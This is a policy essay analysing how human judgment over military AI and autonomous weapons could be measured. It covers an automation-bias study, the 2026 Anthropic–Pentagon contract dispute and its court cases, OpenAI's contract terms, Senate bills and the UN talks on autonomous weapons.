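People may accept a machine's answer even when nobody is pressuring them. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied automation bias in a military task by surveying about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz is the former Pentagon official whose job was to update Directive 3000.09.

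Participants had to decide whether an airplane belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they saw ten partly or wholly obscured airplanes, for either ten or seven seconds each. They gave an answer, and in most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. Each recommendation was randomly right or wrong, and came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", with either extensive testing and training or training still under way.

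Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with a recommendation. There were only two possible answers and half of the recommendations were wrong, so the advice was no better than chance and must have contradicted the participant only about half the time. If nobody abandoned an answer that the advice confirmed, people followed the advice in about 46 percent of disagreements (0.23 ÷ 0.5).

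They did not know that, and they had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, so relying on a supposedly well-tested adviser was fairly sensible. When the adviser was an AI, those with perfect practice scores switched 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got every practice round wrong.

Participants who were moderately familiar with AI were the most likely to switch to its answer. Their estimated chance of switching was 29 percent, compared with 19 percent for the least familiar and 22 percent for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. A short introductory course could therefore make operators more overconfident.

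People also deferred to human advisers. When the adviser had extensive training, people switched more often for the human analyst than for the AI. This fits the Minab case, in which the misleading information may have come from an old database rather than an algorithm.

The experiment is a limited guide to how real operators behave. Its main measure counts every switch, including sensible ones from a wrong answer to a right one. The harder rounds combined less time with worse images, so the results cannot isolate the effect of time. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake. Trained crews might do better, but in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), whose cases include Army and Navy air defense, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita warn that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors. Participants also formed their own opinion before they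 saw the advice, whereas the Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile from the start. An operator who sees the machine's answer first probably finds it harder to reject.

### Does the software choose the targets?

In the CSIS paper that proposes extending Directive 3000.09 to software, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that such software can select and engage targets in the directive's sense. It can combine sensor data, assign targets and determine when and what to strike, and the drone it sends only carries out the decision. They expect it to do this "soon" without a human in the loop. A summary in Small Wars Journal's *The drone is not the weapon. The software commanding it is* (2026) goes further, stating that the software is "already selecting and engaging".

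Bondar and Mande's argument relies heavily on Ukraine, where drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. Hitting one target with one small drone can take three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander who decides whether to attack. An army that uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month has a strong reason to replace some of those people with software. The Pentagon made the Maven Smart System a formal, permanent program in March 2026, but Bondar and Mande note that it was designed for intelligence and targeting, not to direct thousands of drones in real time.

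One objection to saying that the software chooses the target is that a human still decides. According to The Decoder, under US doctrine commanders decide whether to strike a target and must distinguish military from civilian objects. Under the directive, too, a weapon can find and rank targets and still be semi-autonomous if an operator selects the target. There is also a good moral reason to insist that a human makes the choice, because it becomes harder to hold a commander responsible for a bad strike if everyone agrees that the software chose the target.

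The Brennan Center, a policy institute, argues that relying on AI to select or justify targets can lead to mistakes even if people make the final decisions. AI models can produce false analysis that sounds persuasive, and commanders in a hurry are more likely to accept it.

Suppose the software proposes 100 targets and an officer approves them all. She is making the decisions if she would have noticed and refused a bad target. But if she cannot tell a bad target from a good one, the same 100 strikes would have happened without her, and the software has effectively selected the targets. Her approval rate does not distinguish these cases, because a careful officer with an excellent list would also approve all 100. Testers could distinguish them by planting errors in the list, as Ortega did with her gunners.

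### Time, workload, information and refusal

These cases suggest four things to measure. The first is time, measured from when the operator can see the relevant information to the last moment when a refusal would still work. A minimum time is not enough by itself, since the Tornado's crew died even though the operators had a minute, three times as long as the alleged check on each of Lavender's targets.

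Workload determines how much of that time each target actually gets. If *n* reviewers each work *h* hours on *N* targets, and each target needs *k* reviewers, the average time per review is:

*t* = *nh* / *Nk*

If 50 reviewers work ten-hour shifts and two of them must review each of 1,000 targets, they have an average of 15 minutes per review. If new software doubles the number of targets and the staff stays the same, they have seven and a half minutes. Too little work is also a problem. An Army general described a Patriot operator's day to Hawley's team as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." An average over the whole day would make that workload look very light.

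Extra time helps little without independent information, meaning evidence from a source other than the one the machine used. Suppose a database is wrong about one target in 100. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of the errors using a separate source reduces the rate to one in 1,000, while one who consults the same database leaves it at one in 100, however long she looks. Independent information can be as simple as a recent satellite photograph or the second identification code that the Patriot battery lacked.

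To have the power to refuse, operators need a working halt button and the authority to say no without damaging their careers. They also need to know which mode the weapon is in, as the F-18 case showed. The system's default matters too, because if operators do nothing, a Patriot fires in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode.

Making refusal the default also has dangers. After the F-18 was shot down, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defense, without approval from its own controllers. Hawley thought getting approval would often take too long against a ballistic missile. No more ballistic missiles came during that campaign, so his concern was not tested.

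## The 2026 contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, the Pentagon banned Anthropic, one of its main AI suppliers, because the company would not drop two restrictions from its contract terms. One barred the use of its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare". Both sides said publicly that they did not want weapons that operate without people, and it is hard to tell from their statements which real weapons they disagreed about.

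### From two restrictions to a ban

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see what the Pentagon asked the model to do. In July 2025, with the restrictions in place, the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

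That fall, the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

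Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He threatened to otherwise designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

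The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal determination on March 3. The following morning his under secretary for research, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

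### Anthropic's case: the models are not reliable enough

Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability, not principle. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) calls partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine vital and accepts that fully autonomous ones may prove critical too. But he says current frontier models "are simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would endanger troops and civilians. He says the Pentagon did not accept his offer of joint research to make these weapons more reliable.

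Amodei's statement gives no error rate or test result that would show a model was ready, so a program manager could not have worked out when the restriction would end. A manufacturer may well know more than its customer about how a product fails, but the Pentagon could answer that it must already test weapons before fielding them, whatever a vendor thinks.

A promise to obey the law did not satisfy Amodei because, in his view, the law has not caught up with AI and so still permits some mass surveillance. He points out that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

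### The Pentagon's case: a vendor does not set the limits

Hegseth told Amodei that his concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the Pentagon. In a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Todd Blanche of the Justice Department likewise wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

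The argument against letting a vendor control lawful military uses is serious, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and officers need to know before an operation whether their software is available for it. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves that control. Michael said, as an example, that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in a meeting on December 4, 2025, that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction, but there is no time to call when a rocket is 12 seconds from a base.

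Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Amodei said the company had never objected to any particular military operation.

"All lawful uses" is also imprecise. US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment". If the law is the only limit, the Pentagon's own lawyers and commanders decide what is appropriate. The Pentagon thinks they should, but a vendor that accepts the term learns little about what the Pentagon will do.

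### Which weapons the words would have covered

Amodei defines fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. On the day he published this definition, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. The two descriptions sound almost the same, but the directive's category is wider than either because it includes weapons a crew can halt.

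Suppose an AI model chose the targets in each of these systems:

| System | Autonomous under the directive? | "Fully autonomous" to Amodei? | "Without human involvement" to Parnell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting aid, gunner approves every shot | No | No | No |
| C-RAM gun on automatic, crew can halt it | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Drone that hunts radars after launch, nobody can recall it | Yes | Yes, unless the launch decision counts as being in the loop | Only if the launch decision does not count as involvement |
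| Swarm sent after tanks that have since scattered, nobody can recall it | Unclear | Depends on whether the original order still counts | Depends on whether the original order still counts |

Anthropic and the Pentagon would probably have agreed about the first two cases. They could have disagreed about the drone and the swarm only if they disagreed about whether deciding to launch counts as having a human in the loop. If it does, as the official who said "always been in the loop" seems to have assumed, Anthropic's restriction would have prohibited almost nothing.

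The usage policy's phrase "lethal autonomous warfare" is also hard to apply, because whether a weapon is lethal can depend on what it hits. A gun that shoots down rockets is not normally lethal, but it would be if it hit a helicopter.

Both descriptions would also allow an officer to approve targets from an AI-generated list after spending 20 seconds on each. Anthropic was willing to let the military use Claude in operational planning, and its restriction concerned whether a human was in the loop at all. It did not address whether the officer could recognize and refuse a bad target.

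The two sides could have reduced the uncertainty by listing permitted and prohibited functions in the contract, for example "may rank targets for an operator" or "may not release a weapon after the data link fails". They would still have disagreed about who had the right to write it.

### OpenAI's clause and the policy behind it

On February 27, the day of the ban, OpenAI signed an agreement letting the Pentagon use its models on classified networks, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI published some of the wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes", but the system may not direct autonomous weapons on its own where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

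OpenAI describes its red line as a ban on using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract clause is much narrower, because it applies only where another rule already requires human control. The Pentagon's directive instead requires human judgment, which people can exercise when they decide to deploy a weapon. The clause may therefore have no effect on a weapon that officials have approved to select its own targets. It could matter for a weapon approved only as semi-autonomous, because commanders have to use each weapon in line with its approval. Even then, the Pentagon would only be promising OpenAI to follow its own rules. That promise has some value because OpenAI could end the contract if the Pentagon broke them.

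The Pentagon can also change those rules. Suppose its policy requires an operator to select every target for a certain drone, and a new directive drops that requirement. If the clause refers to the policy in force at signing, OpenAI's restriction on that drone remains. If it refers to current policy, the restriction ends when the directive takes effect, even if no one amends the contract.

OpenAI says the second reading is correct, because the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". The published wording supports this only in part. It gives the directive's date, January 25, 2023, in a sentence about testing but not in the sentence about human control, and a Pentagon lawyer could argue that the parties left the date out deliberately. Other parts of the contract may settle the point, but OpenAI has not published them. The question could soon matter in practice, because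 the president ordered an update to the directive and it is overdue. Even if OpenAI is right, the contract would preserve only the 2023 text, which does not define "appropriate".

Besides the clause, OpenAI runs its own safety software and provides its models only through the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a drone's onboard computer. The cloud requirement is an operational threshold because an inspector can check where a model runs. OpenAI argues that this requirement rules out fully autonomous weapons, which would need the model on board. The argument is convincing for a drone that has lost its data link, but a model in a data center could still choose targets for drones that stay connected. This kind of arrangement led CSIS to propose extending the directive to software.

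The company also promises "cleared OpenAI personnel in the loop", meaning engineers and safety researchers who help the government use the system. They do not approve strikes, so "in the loop" has yet another meaning here.

A contract document that the Pentagon released to The Intercept described special OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", another undefined threshold. A government lawyer at first confirmed that the document was the signed version, but OpenAI says it rejected this wording, and the Pentagon says no active contract with the company contains it. Testers can measure how often a model refuses, but "minimal" does not specify an acceptable rate or distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones.

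OpenAI's terms are harder still to compare with those of other vendors. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, complained to the Pentagon that it had given virtually no details of the contracts.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26, and on August 27 she ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond. She also found that the company did not fit the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary".

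The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reviewed the designation under the other law, a 2018 act on procurement security. On April 8 it refused to suspend the designation, and on September 25 it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing national security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

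Lin had considered the same fear baseless. Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government did not rebut that evidence. The government's remaining worry was that the company might secretly alter a model before delivery.

The unpredictability of AI models supported arguments on both sides. Anthropic gave it as a reason to keep Claude out of fully autonomous weapons. At the oral argument in May, Katsas treated it as a reason to distrust the supplier, saying that "the model is still unpredictable" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so Katsas's reasoning would also give it reason to distrust its other AI suppliers.

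On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed several rulings that favored the executive since 2018.

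Anthropic's claims concern how the government treated the company, so the courts could decide them without defining "lethal autonomous warfare". A victory would not restore the company's contract. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI vendor, and as of September officials expected to finish moving all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The dispute has prompted bills in Congress that would set limits by statute.

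### What NSPM-11 asks of a contracting officer

President Trump's national security memorandum of June 5 turned the Pentagon's position into a general policy. It directs agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes these companies as ones that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology.

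The order allows agencies to terminate such contracts "for default or for convenience" (quoted in Barbee-Garrett, Crawford and colleagues, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). The government can terminate for convenience without anyone being at fault, and it normally pays for the work done. A termination for default means the contractor failed to perform. The contractor may then have to pay the extra cost of a replacement, and the termination damages its chances of winning later contracts.

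A contracting officer therefore has to judge what a vendor's restriction is for. A company that sells software for identifying vehicles might write in its terms, "Do not use in heavy smoke, where we have not tested it." This limits a lawful use, but it also gives the buyer a warning they need. If the officer counted it toward a "pattern of conduct", other vendors would learn not to disclose their products' weaknesses.

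Anthropic's restriction was harder to judge because Anthropic wrote a claim about reliability as a ban. An officer reviewing such a clause could ask for the test results behind it and turn them into a performance requirement. For example, testers can check a requirement that the system must stop if it loses contact with the operator, which also fits the memorandum's requirement for controllable AI. If the vendor had no results and objected to the use itself, the officer would at least know that the disagreement was about policy.

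The officer should also keep the company's public statements out of the file. Lin's ruling suggests that the government can decline a vendor's terms but cannot punish the vendor for criticizing it in the press. The Washington court's decision makes that limit less certain.

The memorandum also requires companies to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying an AI system that troops depend on, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. This rule could cause more difficulty for OpenAI than for Anthropic, which could not change a deployed model anyway. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safety software and updates the classifiers that check for forbidden uses. If it tightened a classifier and the system began refusing some requests, the Pentagon could call that degrading the system and OpenAI could call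 it enforcing the contract. The contracting officer would need terms specifying which updates require approval and how quickly the government must answer.

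## The US Senate's and the UN's attempts to spell out human judgment

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a list of what people should be able to do with an autonomous weapon, such as supervise it and stop it. Diplomats at the United Nations had been working on a similar list for years. Both groups were trying to turn a vague standard into functional requirements, which state what people must be able to do but don't set a numerical threshold. Some of these requirements would be easy to test, but others contain words like "when appropriate", which leave the decision with the officials who already make it. Neither list was binding as of December 8, 2026.

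### How the committee wrote its list

Democratic senators introduced several bills on military AI in early June. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) connects the committee's proposals to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The committee worked mainly from the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, by Senators Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island. According to Arms Control Today, the Republican majority accepted the Coons-Reed text into its draft of the fiscal year 2027 defense act.

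Coons and Reed wanted AI and autonomy in the Pentagon to have "continuous and rigorous human oversight". The committee's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) changed this to "appropriate human oversight". "Continuous" would be easier for an inspector to verify, by checking whether someone was on watch at all hours. But nobody can continuously oversee a missile that has flown beyond the horizon, so the committee may have had a practical reason to drop the word.

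Section 1647 of the committee's bill calls for "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" and lists capabilities that the Coons-Reed bill did not spell out. Many of these probably came from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, since Arms Control Today reports that the committee used substantial portions of it.

Section 1647 also appears to define "appropriate levels of human judgment", the central phrase of Directive 3000.09, but its two levels describe danger rather than judgment. A weapon is at Level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and at Level 2 if the risk would be moderate to high. A program manager who learns that a weapon is at Level 2 still does not know what its operators must be able to judge. The Coons-Reed bill has the same two levels, and nothing else in it depends on a weapon's level.

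AI software is at Level 2 if its failure would severely affect a mission, but also if it uses data that medical privacy rules protect, so a program that schedules dental appointments could need Level 2 "human judgment".

### What an inspector could check

| Requirement | Could an inspector check it as written? |
|---|---|
| Operators can supervise the weapon during a mission | Hardly, because "supervise" could mean anything from watching a screen to approving each shot |
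| Commanders or operators can intervene or stop the use of force at all stages | Partly, by trying to stop the weapon at each stage |
| Operators can take manual control if the weapon is degraded, jammed, deceived or attacked | Partly, by jamming it on a test range |
| Operators have sufficient information on the weapon's status and decision logic | Partly, by questioning operators during an exercise |
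| The weapon keeps records of target selection, decision logic and operators' actions | Mostly, by asking an outsider to reconstruct a test engagement |
| The weapon works as anticipated in realistic tests and is "sufficiently robust" | Only that the tests took place, since "sufficiently" has no pass mark |
| The Pentagon keeps a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses | Yes, by comparing its entries with the logs of tests and missions |

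The first five requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". Supervision, intervention and manual control have a further condition, "when appropriate given system design".

Some exception of this kind is sensible, because a rule that operators must be able to stop every weapon at every stage would ban many ordinary missiles. But this wording lets a manufacturer use a weapon's design to justify the lack of a control. For example, a manufacturer could leave the data link out of a drone to save money, which would prevent the operator from intervening after launch, and then argue that intervention is not appropriate for a drone without a link. The committee could have avoided this by requiring a means of intervention unless the approving official explained in writing why the weapon should not have one.

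Without that condition, "at all stages" would give testers a clear procedure. They could start a mock attack and try to stop it while the weapon is searching, after it has chosen a target and after it has fired. They would still have to decide how quickly the weapon must respond.

The requirement for manual control has a different weakness, which is that an enemy who jams a drone's data link also cuts off the person who is supposed to take over. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a bill by Senator Adam Schiff of California, handles this problem better. It bars an unmanned weapon that loses contact from selecting and attacking any target that an authorized operator has not already selected. Testers can check this by cutting the link, driving a new vehicle into view and watching what the drone does. A drone that went looking for another target would fail. The Switchblade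 600 can keep pursuing a target after losing its link, but it would probably pass because an operator chose that target.

Schiff's rule would have a military drawback. Armies want autonomy partly because jamming is so common, and an enemy who knew about the rule could jam American drones to stop them from starting new attacks. However, the rule makes the choice clear enough for Congress to decide whether to accept that drawback.

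Testers could check whether operators have "sufficient information" by freezing the display during an exercise and asking them what the weapon is about to do and why. The bill does not specify how many should answer correctly. The term "decision logic" also suits a gun with fixed rules better than one with a neural network, since engineers often cannot explain why a network produced a particular output.

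Records are easier to check. An officer who was absent from a test could try to work out from the records what the weapon detected, what it recommended and what the operator did. If she could not, the records would also be inadequate for reviewing a real attack. A drone that destroys itself on impact would have to transmit its records beforehand, but one that does not could still comply, because the requirement applies only "to the maximum extent practicable".

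The repository could become one of the most useful items on the list, even though it would not immediately make any particular weapon safer. Officials who want to set a pass mark need to know how often weapons fail and how often operators notice.

### Testing, training and review

The Coons-Reed bill gives the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation a long list of testing duties. Some could produce clear evidence. For example, if a software update gives a weapon a new operating state, testers must examine how it behaves in that state. Others, such as making controls "readily understandable to trained operators", need a standard that the bill does not provide.

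Arms Control Today reports that the Pentagon's budget request would also cut funding for the director's office by two-thirds.

The committee added regular assessments of whether operators can identify targets and assess threats manually. An inspector could check the dates and results. With such a rule, the Army might have learned before 2003 that Patriot crews were losing their skill at tracking aircraft. The committee also wanted operators to be able to report doubts about a weapon's reliability or its controls without fear of reprisal.

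Section 1647 would put much of the directive's review process into law, but one official would verify the weapon, instead of three senior officials at each stage. That official would be an under secretary or a designee of the Secretary of Defense, and would consult the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before development, the official would have to verify that the design can accommodate "varying levels of human oversight without requiring redesign". Testers can check this by switching a weapon like C-RAM, the gun that shoots down rockets, from automatic fire to a mode in which a person approves each shot.

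Each verification would last three years, a numerical threshold that is easy to apply. But the bill also treats a "substantially similar variant" of a verified weapon as verified, so officials would still have to decide which variants are similar enough to qualify.

The bill does not mention the directive's waiver, as Basumallik and colleagues point out, so it is unclear whether the Deputy Secretary could still waive the review in an emergency.

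### Weapons that would not have to comply

Both the Coons-Reed bill and the committee's version would exempt from the list operator-supervised weapons that intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks" on their own, as long as they target equipment. Unlike the directive's similar one, this exemption does not require the weapon to be protecting people, so it would cover even a C-RAM gun at an unstaffed depot.

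The committee's text would probably also exempt a Patriot battery in automatic mode. If so, it would not require the battery's operators to have sufficient information, which the crew that shot down the Tornado lacked.

Another exemption covers autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Under it, the Pentagon would not have to put its office software through a weapons review. But the maker of a program that recommends targets could also argue that its product is not a weapon, even though section 1647 expressly extends the review to "artificial intelligence capabilities". The exemption could therefore reopen the gap in the directive that worried CSIS.

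Coons and Reed included an exemption that would let a weapon operate without continuous human monitoring if the Secretary reviewed it and found it "safer and more reliable" than verified alternatives with continuous supervision. The Secretary would have to notify the congressional defense committees, and any one committee could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days.

This approach makes sense if the purpose of oversight is to prevent mistakes. If an unsupervised weapon hits fewer wrong targets than a supervised one, requiring supervision leads to more deaths. Testers can also compare the two weapons by putting them through the same trials and counting the errors. But the result would depend heavily on the trials. A weapon that does better in an empty desert might do worse in a city, and the Secretary would choose where to test it.

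The sponsors' own summary, Office of Senator Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026), describes a requirement for manual override until AI reaches a reliability threshold "comparable to manned systems". This is a lower bar than requiring AI to be safer, because a system slightly worse than a manned one could still be comparable to it.

### "Select and engage" or "identify, select, or engage"

Two of the other Senate bills differ on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656), from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, follows the directive and covers a weapon that can "select and engage" targets without further intervention by an operator. Schiff's bill (S. 4697) covers one that can "identify, select, or engage" them, so a weapon needs to do only one of the three by itself.

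| System | Autonomous under S. 4656? | Autonomous under S. 4697? |
|---|---|---|
| C-RAM gun on automatic | Yes | Yes |
| Armored vehicle that identifies targets, while the gunner chooses one and fires | No | Yes |
| Missile that homes in on a tank a soldier has chosen | No | Yes, because it engages the tank by itself |
| Gun that a soldier aims and fires by remote control | No | No |

Schiff's definition would cover the armored vehicle for which Hall and Ortega, the two invented program managers, were buying a targeting aid. It would also cover missiles that few people regard as autonomous. Schiff may not have intended this, because his next sentence, on weapons that people supervise, returns to the phrase "select and engage".

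In practice, the difference is smaller than it looks. Schiff's design rules also apply to semi-autonomous weapons if they use AI to generate, prioritize, recommend or engage targets. A missile without AI would fall outside those rules, whichever label it had. Although Gillibrand's definition leaves out the armored vehicle, another part of her bill covers AI that recommends targets for lethal operations. Before the military could deploy that AI, the department would have to test it, document its known limitations and set out procedures for overriding it, and a senior official would then have to approve it in writing. The requirements apply "as appropriate to the application", so the official would again have some discretion.

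Gillibrand's bill also defines "local defense", which the directive leaves undefined. The term means defending a specifically defined area or valuable object for a specifically defined period that officials have approved for the system. An inspector could check whether a gun was still switched on after its approved period ended.

Schiff's bill is the most specific about who must exercise judgment. For each engagement or class of engagements, the military would have to identify a "designated commander" who exercises "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". It is easy to check whether someone has been named. But the bill defines this person as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. That officer may be a general hundreds of miles away who is responsible for hundreds of weapons, and a captain who can see the target might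 exercise better judgment.

Both senators take their definition of AI from 15 U.S.C. 9401, which has no oversight test. Coons and Reed do the same, but they define "autonomy" as a capability that lets a system act automatically or govern itself "with minimal human oversight". They do not define "minimal". Section 1645 of the committee's bill, on attacks against AI systems, still uses section 238(g) to define AI.

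### The negotiated bill of December 2026

The full Senate did not take up the committee's bill in July. A motion to move toward debating it, which normally needs 60 votes, failed 50 to 46 on July 14, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). The House passed its own version of the defense act on July 22.

According to Basumallik and colleagues, the House draft had directed the Pentagon to update its own policy on autonomous weapons within a year of the act becoming law. The new policy would need procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorizing, supervising and terminating the use of force, so an inspector could ask for their names. The House left the rest to the department, while the Senate committee wrote much more of the policy itself.

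On December 8, the committee's leaders released a compromise between the committee's bill and the House-passed one (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). They did not say in the announcement how they had reconciled the two bills' approaches to autonomous weapons. The compromise still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature, so a program manager should check the enacted text before relying on the committee's wording.

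Section 226 of the compromise, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, covers "operational autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels". Autonomy can be easier to measure than oversight. The Navy could, for example, require a vessel to sail for 30 days without help and then time it. This requirement would set a minimum for what the vessel can do alone, but a vessel could meet it even if no one had a way to stop an attack.

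### "Meaningful human control"

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. During much of the talks, campaigners and many governments have asked for "meaningful human control", a phrase the British organization Article 36 popularized in 2013. They generally mean that people should understand a weapon and its surroundings well enough to decide about an attack and be able to influence what happens.

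"Meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate" or "significant", but the bigger disagreement has been over "control". The United States prefers "judgment". A commander can exercise judgment by deciding to launch a weapon that nobody can then recall, whereas "control" suggests that people keep some influence after the launch.

By 2025, government experts in Geneva were discussing a draft that called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combined the two sides' preferred words and kept the word "appropriate".

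The draft also listed measures states should take, including limits on the types of target a weapon may attack, how long it operates and the area it covers. States can set these limits without settling the argument about words. A commander who cannot recall a drone can still control it in advance by restricting it to enemy radars in one valley for 30 minutes. Testers can then check whether it stays within those restrictions.

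The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, made more demanding proposals in 2021. It wanted states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as unpredictable ones, meaning those whose effects nobody can "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and on the situations in which armies could use them, for example by allowing them only where no civilians are present. People would also have to be able to supervise a weapon and intervene in time.

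The ban on targeting people is the easiest of these to apply. C-RAM could still shoot at rockets, but its crew could not set it to fire automatically at people near the fence. The ban on unpredictable weapons would be harder to apply, because "sufficiently" is another threshold without a measure. "In time" also needs a measure.

### Why time and area belong together

The limits on time and area depend on each other, as the swarm that flies toward a tank formation shows. Suppose the tanks scatter at 20 kilometers per hour. After *t* hours, each could be anywhere within 20*t* kilometers of where reconnaissance saw it, so the area that the drones may have to search, in square kilometers, is:

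*A* = π(20*t*)²

The area is about 35 square kilometers after 10 minutes, about 140 after 20 minutes, and more than 1,250 after an hour. Each time the delay doubles, the area quadruples, and so does the number of farms and villages in it if they are evenly spread.

A limit of, say, 35 square kilometers would settle whether the drones may keep searching, even if officials still disagreed about whether the scattered tanks were the group the commander chose. The commander could set a smaller limit near a town and a larger one in a desert.

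The United States already accepts much of this for its own weapons. The committee's bill keeps the directive's rule on the time and area of engagements. Schiff's bill also limits the weapon to a designated set of targets and requires explicit human authorization before any of these limits can be expanded. American objections to a treaty are therefore more about who sets such limits and whether they become international law than about whether they are useful.

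Inspection is a harder problem for a treaty than for an American statute. Pentagon testers can examine a drone's software and try the drone out on a range, but few governments would let foreign inspectors do the same. Two drones can look identical even if only one waits for an operator's approval, and a software update can quickly turn one into the other.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

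States met in Geneva from November 16 to decide whether to negotiate a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. By the middle of the week, 98 of them supported one, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a count by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate it within a year. The Guardian, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), put the number at more than 100. The supporters argued that autonomous weapons raise entirely new challenges.

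Russia has long argued that existing international law is enough. The United States has opposed a single fixed standard of human involvement, but a treaty could instead require each state to set and record limits for each weapon.

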